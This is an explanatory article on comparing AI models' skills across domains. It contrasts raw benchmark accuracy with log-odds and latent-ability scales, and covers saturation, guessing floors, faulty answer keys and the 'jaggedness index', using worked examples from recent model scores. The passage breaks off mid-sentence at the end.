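# Raw accuracy and latent-ability scales for comparing AI skill across domains

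## What is being compared when an AI model's skills are set side by side?

Developers and researchers judge an AI model largely by testing it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results, and it covers a domain, or area of skill, such as mathematics or coding. The simplest way to report the outcome is raw accuracy, the share of questions or tasks the model gets right. Current models do far better in some domains than in others, but it is hard to say how much better, because a score depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

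OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and 18.1% on the same benchmarks. The gap between the two scores is 56 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 65 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By this arithmetic the newer model is more even, but a difference in percentage points may not measure a difference in skill.

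Other scores in the announcement give reason for doubt. ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, but GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. That 58-point gap is slightly wider than the one between mathematics and business workflows, even though both tests cover the same narrow skill, so most of it must come from differences between the tests. OpenAI also built a new version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, out of concern that models might have already seen the older ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Some of the drop from 100% may come from harder tasks and some from the loss of any advantage from earlier exposure, but the percentages alone don't show how much comes from each.

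### Jagged skill

Many writers call the unevenness of AI skill "jaggedness". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, credit the word to a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues on AI and the productivity of knowledge workers. That study found that whether AI could do a task had little to do with how hard people thought the task was. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner traces the word to Ethan Mollick, one of the study's co-authors, and says the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped spread it. The word is still in use, and thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick described a model released in November 2026 as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

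In Toner's examples, some of the best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level questions that can't be answered with a web search, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. This is surprising because we judge difficulty by what people find hard, and most people find the second task trivial and the first impossible.

Morris and colleagues call a model jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one, so a model that follows the human pattern counts as smooth however much its skills vary. Unevenness can be defined more simply, without a human reference, as how much one model's skill differs from domain to domain. But applying this definition still requires some way to tell when skill at mathematics equals skill at coding, and a human baseline is one of several ways to do that.

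A spread is a single number for how uneven a model's scores are across benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, 51.4% on AutomationBench and 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The gap between its highest and lowest scores is 18.5 points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the scores from their average, is 7.8 points. Either number can serve as the spread, and both depend on which benchmarks are included. For example, adding GPT-6 Astra's 29.8% on RoboDojo to its mathematics and workflow scores widens its gap from 56 points to 68.

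### From ability to expected score

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, distinguish scoring from measuring with the example of a mercury thermometer. The height of the mercury is a score, a number read off the instrument. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. A benchmark percentage needs a similar account of how skill produces right answers before it measures anything.

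The usual account starts from latent ability, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from scores and place on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Each question or benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale. A curve known as the link function then turns ability minus difficulty into an expected score. The most familiar choice is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

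Here e is the constant 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, e^0 is 1, so the expected score is 1/2, or 50%. A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model is expected to get half marks. When ability is one unit above difficulty, e^−1 is 0.37, so the expected score is 1/1.37, or 73%. At two units above, it is 88%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100% and never reaches either, so the same gain in ability changes the score less there. This simple version also gives every benchmark the same slope, which is how quickly the score rises with ability, but real benchmarks have different slopes.

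The formula also works in reverse, so we can calculate ability minus difficulty from the chance of success. Under the logistic curve, this difference equals the log-odds, or logit, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Score | Odds of success | Log-odds (ability minus difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1 to 7.4 | −2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
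| 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 98% | 55 to 1 | 4 |

Each extra unit multiplies the odds by the same factor, 2.7, wherever on the scale it falls.

Converting accuracy to log-odds does not remove the effect of the test's difficulty. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a model that answers 47 of 60 questions correctly and is claimed to have an ability of 2.3. Its score is 78%, or 1.3 in log-odds. If all the questions are equally hard, that score supports the claim only when their difficulty is about 1.0. On easier questions, the same score would indicate a lower ability.

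GPT-6 Astra's two scores raise the same problem. Its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is 3.7 in log-odds, and its 41.4% on AutomationBench is −0.3, a gap of 4.1 when calculated from unrounded values. This gap is the difference between the model's two abilities plus however much harder AutomationBench is than FrontierMath Tier 4, and one model's scores are not enough to separate the two.

Comparing two models on the same two benchmarks is safer, because each benchmark's difficulty is the same for both models and cancels out. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the log-odds of success rose by 2.1 in mathematics and by 1.2 on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows. If the logistic curve fits both benchmarks with the same slope, ability grew by about one unit more in mathematics than in business workflows.

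### What the numbers on a scale allow

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers can support. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal. The runner in second place may be a tenth of a second or a full minute behind the winner, and the places don't show which.

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30. But the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice as heavy as 10 kilograms, and that ratio is the same in any unit.

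Raw accuracy is a ratio scale for the number of right answers, so a model that scores 80% has answered twice as many questions correctly as one that scores 40%. It is a much weaker scale of skill. On a single benchmark, a higher score suggests more ability, apart from luck and familiarity with the questions, but going from 40% to 50% may take a different amount of extra skill than going from 85% to 95%. Between two benchmarks, a higher score may not even indicate more skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100.0% on one benchmark and 42.4% on another for the same kind of task.

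A spread, whether a plain gap or a standard deviation, is made of differences, so it is meaningful only on a scale where differences are meaningful. Latent scales aim to be interval scales. The research group Epoch AI fits logistic curves that relate models' positions on a single latent scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to their scores on many benchmarks. It describes the index as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, although a value on its own means nothing. This equality comes from the curve Epoch AI chose, not from directly observing skill.

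### Evening out or pulling apart

Much of the debate about uneven AI skill is about how the unevenness will change over time. Toner describes several ways the jagged frontier could move. The spikes could grow, the whole frontier could expand evenly, or the hollows could fill in. Many people she talks to expect the hollows to fill, some because they think that once AI can automate AI research, it will be able to fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner thinks unevenness may well last, partly because developers can train models hard on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics and code, but have no comparable signal for business strategy or event planning. She does not rule out that AI eventually surpasses people at most or all tasks. Testing either view requires comparing the spread between skills across generations of models.

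Morris and colleagues propose a "jaggedness index" for comparing a model's skills across tasks. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which gives the model's distance from typical human performance. They cap extreme values, and the index is the standard deviation of the results across tasks. Tracking it from one generation to the next shows whether a model line is becoming more even across tasks, and they suggest that a large change could be an early safety warning.

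Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions per paper, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20 out of 15 on AIME and 41% on ARC-AGI-1, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 14.25 and 75%. The index falls from 1.50 to 0.91, and they conclude that Gemini is becoming smoother. Two tasks are enough to demonstrate the method, but they are weak evidence about Gemini in general.

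The table compares the Gemini example with Claude Fable and OpenAI's models. Claude Fable's gap is the difference between its highest and lowest scores on the three benchmarks given earlier. The scores for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, come from Hindustan Times and OpenAI.

| Older and newer model | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 47 to 20 | 2.4 to 1.8 |
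| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 29 to 19 | 1.2 to 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 65 to 56 | 3.1 to 4.1 |

For Gemini and Claude Fable, the gap narrows on both scales, though the amount depends on the scale. Gemini's gap shrinks by 57% when measured in percentage points, 39% on the jaggedness index and 22% in log-odds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more even than its predecessor in raw accuracy but less even in log-odds.

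The log-odds figure for GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on a mathematics score so close to 100% that one or two more or fewer correct answers would change the figure considerably. The figure also doesn't show which skill was stronger to begin with. Mathematics gained more than business workflows, which widened the gap in ability if the older model was already better at mathematics. If the older model was actually better at business workflows, and AutomationBench is just a much harder test, the same gain would have narrowed the gap.

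## Why do gaps between domains shrink when scores near 0% or 100%?

Percentage points and log-odds can lead to different conclusions about whether a model is becoming more even across domains, because the curve that turns ability into a score is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. An invented model family shows how large the effect can be. Each new model gains the same amount of ability in mathematics and in coding, so coding always stays two units behind. Each domain has one benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and scores follow the logistic curve.

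| Ability in mathematics | Ability in coding | Mathematics score | Coding score | Raw gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 11.9% | 1.8% | 10.1 |
| 0 | −2 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |

The ability gap is two units in every row, but the raw gap grows from 10 points to 46 and then shrinks to less than 2. Someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that the family's skills started out fairly even, became very uneven and then evened out almost completely.

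Gaps shrink because the logistic curve that converts ability into accuracy flattens near 0% and 100%. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the score written as a fraction, so the slope is small whenever the share of right or wrong answers is small. At 50%, accuracy rises at a rate of 25 points per unit of ability, compared with about 11 at 88% and just under 2 at 98%. A model at 98% can gain only two more points, however much it improves.

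When two domains are two units apart in ability, the raw gap between their scores depends on how steep the curve is between them. Scores of 27% and 73% fall on either side of the steepest point, so the gap is 46 points, the largest that two units can produce. At 98.2% and 99.8%, the curve is nearly flat and the gap is only 1.6 points. The same raw gap can therefore come from very different gaps in ability. For example, scores of 88% and 98% are two units apart, but scores of 45% and 55% are only 0.4 units apart.

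A small gap in raw accuracy near 100% can still matter in practice. In the last row, the model gets 1.8% of the coding questions and 0.25% of the mathematics questions wrong, so it fails about seven times as often in coding.

The exact formula depends on the logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves also flatten at the ends. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) justify this shape by assuming that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with ability unless the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard for the model, and that the transitions are gradual.

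Epoch AI's published scores for two mathematics benchmarks follow the first part of the pattern. One is OTIS Mock AIME, which has practice problems in the style of the AIME competition. The other is FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3, the easier but still very hard levels of that benchmark.

| Model | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | Raw gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6% | 0% | 6 |
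| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 38% | 6% | 32 |
| o4-mini, high effort (April 2025) | 82% | 17% | 65 |
| GPT-5, high effort (August 2025) | 91% | 27% | 64 |

The gap between competition problems and FrontierMath has since had to shrink. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. No model can score above 100% on the competition problems, so Fable 5's score on them can be at most 13 points higher.

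### Gaps that come from the tests

Both benchmarks in that table test mathematics, so the 65-point gap is little evidence of whether o4-mini was better at one domain than another. FrontierMath is much harder. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had an even larger gap, scoring 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME.

The invented model family shows why raw accuracy can't separate a difference in ability from a difference in benchmark difficulty. If every model had equal ability in mathematics and coding, but the coding benchmark were two units harder, all the scores in the first table would stay the same, because the curve depends only on ability minus difficulty. The raw gap would still rise to 46 points and then shrink, even though each model is equally able in both domains.

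Raw scores can also hide a real gap in ability. If coding ability is two units lower than ability in the other domain, but the coding benchmark is also two units easier, the two scores are identical at every stage. Equal percentages are evidence of equal skill only if there is separate reason to think the benchmarks are equally hard.

### What floors do

Near the bottom of the curve, many models of different ability get the same score. Ho and colleagues give the example of the first GPT model and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 is much more capable. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 all score 0% on FrontierMath, rounded to the nearest percent, but they score 4%, 6% and 32% on OTIS Mock AIME. A weak model that scores near 0% on hard benchmarks in several domains therefore appears equally skilled in all of them, even though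 its abilities may differ widely.

Strong models can also score near 0%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules a player has to work out. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that people reliably score above 90%, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. At the time, GPT-5.5 could solve about 75% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

The height of the floor depends on the type of question. A model that writes its own answers to hard questions and knows nothing will score about 0%. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns about 25%. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, the curve becomes:

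score = 25% + 75% × (logistic curve)

A model whose ability equals the difficulty now scores 62.5%, halfway between the 25% guessing floor and 100%. If both benchmarks in the invented family use four options, every raw gap shrinks by a quarter, so the largest falls from 46 points to 35.

The distortion is worse when only one benchmark has a guessing floor. Suppose the coding benchmark uses multiple-choice questions with four options and the mathematics benchmark asks for written answers. A model with an ability of −2 in mathematics and −4 in coding scores 12% in mathematics and 26% in coding, so it appears better at coding, where it is weaker. As ability falls further in both domains, the scores approach 0% and 25%, and the 25-point gap reflects only the question format.

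A guessing floor also adds random variation to scores. Two models that guess every answer on a 100-question multiple-choice test will differ by about five points on average, which a reader may mistake for a difference in skill. On a test with written answers, both would score about 0%, so the scores wouldn't rank the models or suggest a false difference between them.

Errors in a benchmark can make scores level off below 100%, as Ho and colleagues note. If 6% of the answer key is wrong in one domain's benchmark and the other domain's has no errors, a model that answers every question correctly will still show a six-point gap between the domains.

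### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models may later get measurably different scores.

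Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance alone could produce:

index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance, and it falls as the number of questions grows. A few benchmarks in the study have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise dominate, so the researchers replace the number of questions with its square root. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high.

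On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores spanned one point, from 98.2% to 99.2%. Using the square root of 500, about 22, as the number of questions gives a standard error of 3.4 points. R is then 0.30 and the index is 0.92, or very high. Using all 500 questions would give a standard error of 0.7 points and an index of about 0.14, which the researchers would class as low.

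Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation. The MATH-500 calculation is a reason for some caution about that count. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of exactly how many are saturated.

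A benchmark can also have a high index when its scores are well below 100%, because the researchers treat the best score so far as the ceiling. The index therefore mostly reflects how tightly the top models cluster. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of about 79%, and the researchers describe it as stagnating. At 79% the curve is still fairly steep, so raw gaps shrink much less than on MATH-500.

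A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference alone was not statistically significant, but age was a consistent predictor when the researchers modelled many properties together. Developers have had more time to optimise for older benchmarks, though the study can't show that this is the cause. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which more questions reduce.

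Some common safeguards against saturation made no reliable difference. Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample included only eight private benchmarks. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were not clearly less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for age. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

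The study drew its benchmarks from developers' reports up to November 2025, and newer models have since pushed more scores towards the ceiling:

- **GPQA Diamond**, the hardest set of questions in GPQA. All six models in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page listed a top three of 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70% on 1 September, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models.
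- **ARC-AGI-1**, the set of visual puzzles. The five models with a score in OpenAI's comparison all got 97.5% or 98.5%.
- **FrontierMath Tier 4**. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, Claude Fable 5 later reached 88%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September.

FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't yet fit the study's definition, because scores in OpenAI's comparison still range from 73.2% to 97.6%. The top models are nearly tied on the other two benchmarks, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that models that answer the same easy questions correctly can still differ on harder ones.

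### What happens when harder tests replace saturated ones

Testers usually respond to saturation by switching to harder benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, removed GPQA Diamond on 4 September 2026 because models had saturated it, and added tests of office work and long documents. It had made a larger change in January, when it replaced three older tests with harder ones. The top score fell from 73 on the previous version to 50 on the new one, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. Such a drop reflects the new tests, since changing the index doesn't reduce the models' ability.

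The raw spread changes for the same reason. In the last row of the invented family, the model scores 99.8% in mathematics and 98.2% in coding. If both benchmarks were five units harder, it would score 73% and 27%. The gap would grow from under 2 points to 46, even though the model's abilities are the same. Changing one benchmark can even reverse the order. If only the mathematics benchmark were four units harder, the model would score 88% in mathematics and 98% in coding, so coding would look like the stronger skill.

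For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, so its scores in mathematics, abstract reasoning and science span only 2.5 points. If Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks done in a command-line terminal, replaces GPQA Diamond, the science score is 64.6% and the span grows to 34 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists Terminal-Bench Science in the current version of its index and GPQA Diamond among its legacy tests.

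The choice of test can also change which of two models looks more uneven. The table lists the scores in OpenAI's comparison for mathematics and three generations of ARC-AGI.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

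With ARC-AGI-2 as the reasoning test, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 9.5 points higher on reasoning than on mathematics and Claude Opus 5 scores 17 points higher, so Opus 5 looks more uneven. With ARC-AGI-3, both models score higher on mathematics, by 75 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 for Opus 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol looks more uneven.

Difficulty may not explain all of that change. ARC-AGI-3 requires a model to explore and plan over many steps, while the earlier versions are static puzzles, so the low scores may partly reflect a weakness that the older tests missed. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is also hard to compare directly with the other two results because, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, it came from a setup that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning between requests.

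New benchmarks can bias a trend in raw spread even when each is a good test. Their creators want questions that current models fail, so a new benchmark usually starts near 0% while older benchmarks in other domains are near 100%. The spread widens when the new test is added and narrows again as models improve on it. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka similarly warns that scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Running the older models on the new benchmarks removes the jump, but those models may all score close to 0%.

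## What changes when scores are converted to log-odds?

The flat ends of the logistic curve squeeze the gaps between domains, so running the curve backwards should restore them. The log-odds transform does this. To see why it works, write p for the score as a fraction and d for ability minus difficulty, and start from the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

1 − p = e^−d / (1 + e^−d)

p / (1 − p) = e^d

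ln(p / (1 − p)) = d

If scores follow the logistic curve, converting them to log-odds recovers ability minus difficulty exactly, however high or low the score. The invented model family's raw gap rose from 10 points to 46 and then fell below 2, but its gap in log-odds is 2 throughout. Log-odds are also convenient because separate effects can be added together. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how language models get worse as their load grows, uses them to express every effect in the same unit.

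Log-odds equal ability minus difficulty only if the assumed curve is correct. The version above gives every benchmark a slope of 1, but with a slope of 2 the log-odds are twice the difference between ability and difficulty. Suppose the mathematics benchmark has a slope of 2 and the coding benchmark a slope of 1. A model that gains one unit of ability in each domain then gains 2 log-odds in mathematics and 1 in coding, so it appears to improve twice as much in mathematics.

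Many benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2. A model with ability 0 scores 50%. A model with ability 2 gets 98% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, which averages 74%. Ability rises by 2, but the log-odds of the overall score rise by only 1.05.

Ho and colleagues tested how well log-odds from single benchmarks track a separate measure of capability, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Log-odds on GPQA Diamond explained 75% of the variation in log task length. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench were worse than guessing the average. The quality of the benchmark therefore matters at least as much as the conversion to log-odds.

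Comparing error rates is a simpler way to stretch the top of the scale. Going from 95% to 99% accuracy cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, a fivefold reduction. The table compares this with the change in log-odds.

| Change in score | Change in errors | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 4% fewer | 1.65 |
| 50% to 90% | Fivefold cut | 2.20 |
| 95% to 99% | Fivefold cut | 1.65 |

Near 100% accuracy, comparing error counts gives nearly the same result as comparing log-odds, because the share of right answers barely changes and the odds depend almost entirely on the errors. The two methods disagree near 0%. A rise from 1% to 5% cuts errors by only about 4%, but in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 95% to 99%.

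### The jaggedness index step by step

The "jaggedness index" of Morris and colleagues relies on human results instead of an assumed curve. It is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which are its distances from the human average in human standard deviations, with a limit of 3 in either direction. Across N tasks, the index J is:

J = √( sum of (z − average z)² / N )

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. The example with two Gemini models uses these figures:

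| | AIME 2025 (out of 15) | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With two tasks, the standard deviation is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91.

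Dividing by a standard deviation is a linear rescaling, so the index keeps raw accuracy's compression near 0% and 100%. The standard deviation is 3.5 marks out of 15 on AIME, or 23 percentage points, and 22.8 points on ARC-AGI-1. One unit of z is therefore about 23 points on either test, and the index is close to the raw gap measured relative to the gap in human scores. People scored about 23 points lower on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1, which adds about 23 points to both of Gemini's gaps, so the index falls by only 39% when the raw gap falls by 57%.

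In log-odds, the gap between mathematics and the puzzles falls by only 22%, from 2.36 to 1.85, because log-odds give more weight to the gain in mathematics. The 34-point gain on the puzzles is about five times the 7-point gain in mathematics in raw accuracy, but only about 1.5 times as large in log-odds.

The index also has a floor that depends on the tests. A model that answered everything correctly would have z-scores of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, giving an index of 0.47. Any stronger model would also get 0.47, whatever its abilities in the two domains. A model that got nothing right would have an index of 0.52. Clipping at 3 doesn't affect these values, because even a perfect score on either test is less than 3 standard deviations above the human average.

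The choice of human comparison group also matters. Morris and colleagues compare Gemini with experts on the mathematics test but not on the visual reasoning test, so zero represents a different group on each. They present the example only to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two benchmarks, and leave estimates for real models to future research. They also mention other ways to handle extreme scores, such as setting the limit at the 99th percentile of human performance.

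A human baseline and log-odds address different problems, so a comparison can use both. Subtracting the log-odds of the human averages from Gemini's log-odds gives a gap of 3.28 for the older model and 2.77 for the newer one, a fall of 16%. This calculation is rough because the log-odds of an average score differ from the average of people's log-odds.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a human sample on ten cognitive faculties, but leaves open how to calculate the score for each one. Part of its comparison uses the human median and 99th percentile. Once each person and system has a score, converting the scores to log-odds keeps them in the same order, so a system's position relative to those two points doesn't change. Distances between faculties, however, would depend on the scale.

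### Correcting for guessing and faulty questions

The plain transform assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. Guessing raises the lower limit and faulty questions reduce the upper one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a curve that allows for both:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × (logistic curve)

They fit this curve to each question, using the answers of 114 models. The floor is roughly the chance of matching the answer key by guessing, though a tempting wrong option can push it lower. The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often, which lowers the fitted ceiling. A low ceiling can also mean that a question is ambiguous or too hard for every model tested.

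Reversing the curve gives a corrected version of the log-odds:

ability − difficulty = ln( (score − floor) / (ceiling − score) )

For a whole benchmark, the floor is usually assumed. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets it at 1 divided by the number of options. With four options and a ceiling of 100%, correcting for the floor changes the log-odds of a 90% score from 2.2 to 1.9, and those of a 30% score from −0.8 to −2.6, so the correction affects weak models most.

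The formula is also least reliable for models that score near chance. In the earlier example, a model with a coding ability of −4 scored about 26% on a four-option benchmark with a difficulty of 0. The exact score is 26.35%, which the formula converts back to −4. Rounding it to 26% gives −4.3, and a score of 27% would give −3.6. The formula gives no answer for scores of 25% or below, which a guessing model will often get by chance.

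The ceiling has a similar effect on strong models. Without a correction for guessing, a score of 94% is 2.75 log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 4.54 if the ceiling is 95%. If GPQA Diamond's ceiling were 95%, the third-placed model in Vals AI's results, with 94.70%, would be at 5.8, and the top two, both just above 95%, would have no defined log-odds.

A measured error rate gives some guidance on where to put the ceiling. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions contain errors. If strong models never matched the answer key on those questions, the ceiling would be 93.5%. If they matched it a quarter of the time by chance, the ceiling would be 95.1%. A score of 94% would be above the lower ceiling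 and would convert to log-odds of 4.4 under the higher one.

Models can do better than chance on faulty questions. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and suggest that the models may have memorised the answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier model had failed to solve them consistently. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, which suggests a maximum score of about 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by information from its training.

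Faults can also raise scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. The best pass rate was already 80.3%, so the broken tasks do not cap scores at 70%.

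Benchmarks also differ in their share of flawed questions, which can create a false gap between domains. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-language model, describes an audit of 15 benchmark sets that removed 0.6% of the questions in AraDiCE-Culture and 18.2% of those in MedAraBench. A model that got every removed question wrong and all the others right would score 99.4% and 81.8% on the original sets. Without a correction, those scores are 3.6 log-odds apart, even though the model made no real mistakes in either domain.

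Repairing the questions removes the need to assume a ceiling. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check the questions, answer keys and grading on six benchmarks, then correct or exclude the faulty items. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the three benchmarks written by experts.

| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
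|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | −0.7 | 1.9 |

After the corrections, the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 29 points to 9, or from 1.2 log-odds to 0.6, and CritPt went from the lowest score to the highest. Much of the apparent unevenness within physics came from faults in the tests and their grading. The scores before and after are not strictly comparable, because the question sets changed. On HLE-Physics, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had got wrong on every attempt. Faulty questions that the model got right at least once stayed in, so its corrected score is probably slightly too high.

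### Scores of 0% and 100%

A perfect score has no log-odds, because the formula divides by a failure rate of zero. A score of 0% has none either, because zero has no logarithm. Including such scores requires replacing them with slightly less extreme values, and the choice of values can determine the result.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The ExploitGym score is −0.3 in log-odds, but 100% has no finite log-odds value, so the size of the gap depends on how the ExploitBench score is converted.

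| Perfect score treated as | Log-odds | Gap to ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 99.9999% | 13.8 | 14.1 |

Researchers do use very different cut-offs. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026), which compares the words that people and models choose to complete a sentence, adds one millionth to every probability. A probability of 0 then becomes −13.8. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models anticipate what users need, adds half a success and half a failure to each count:

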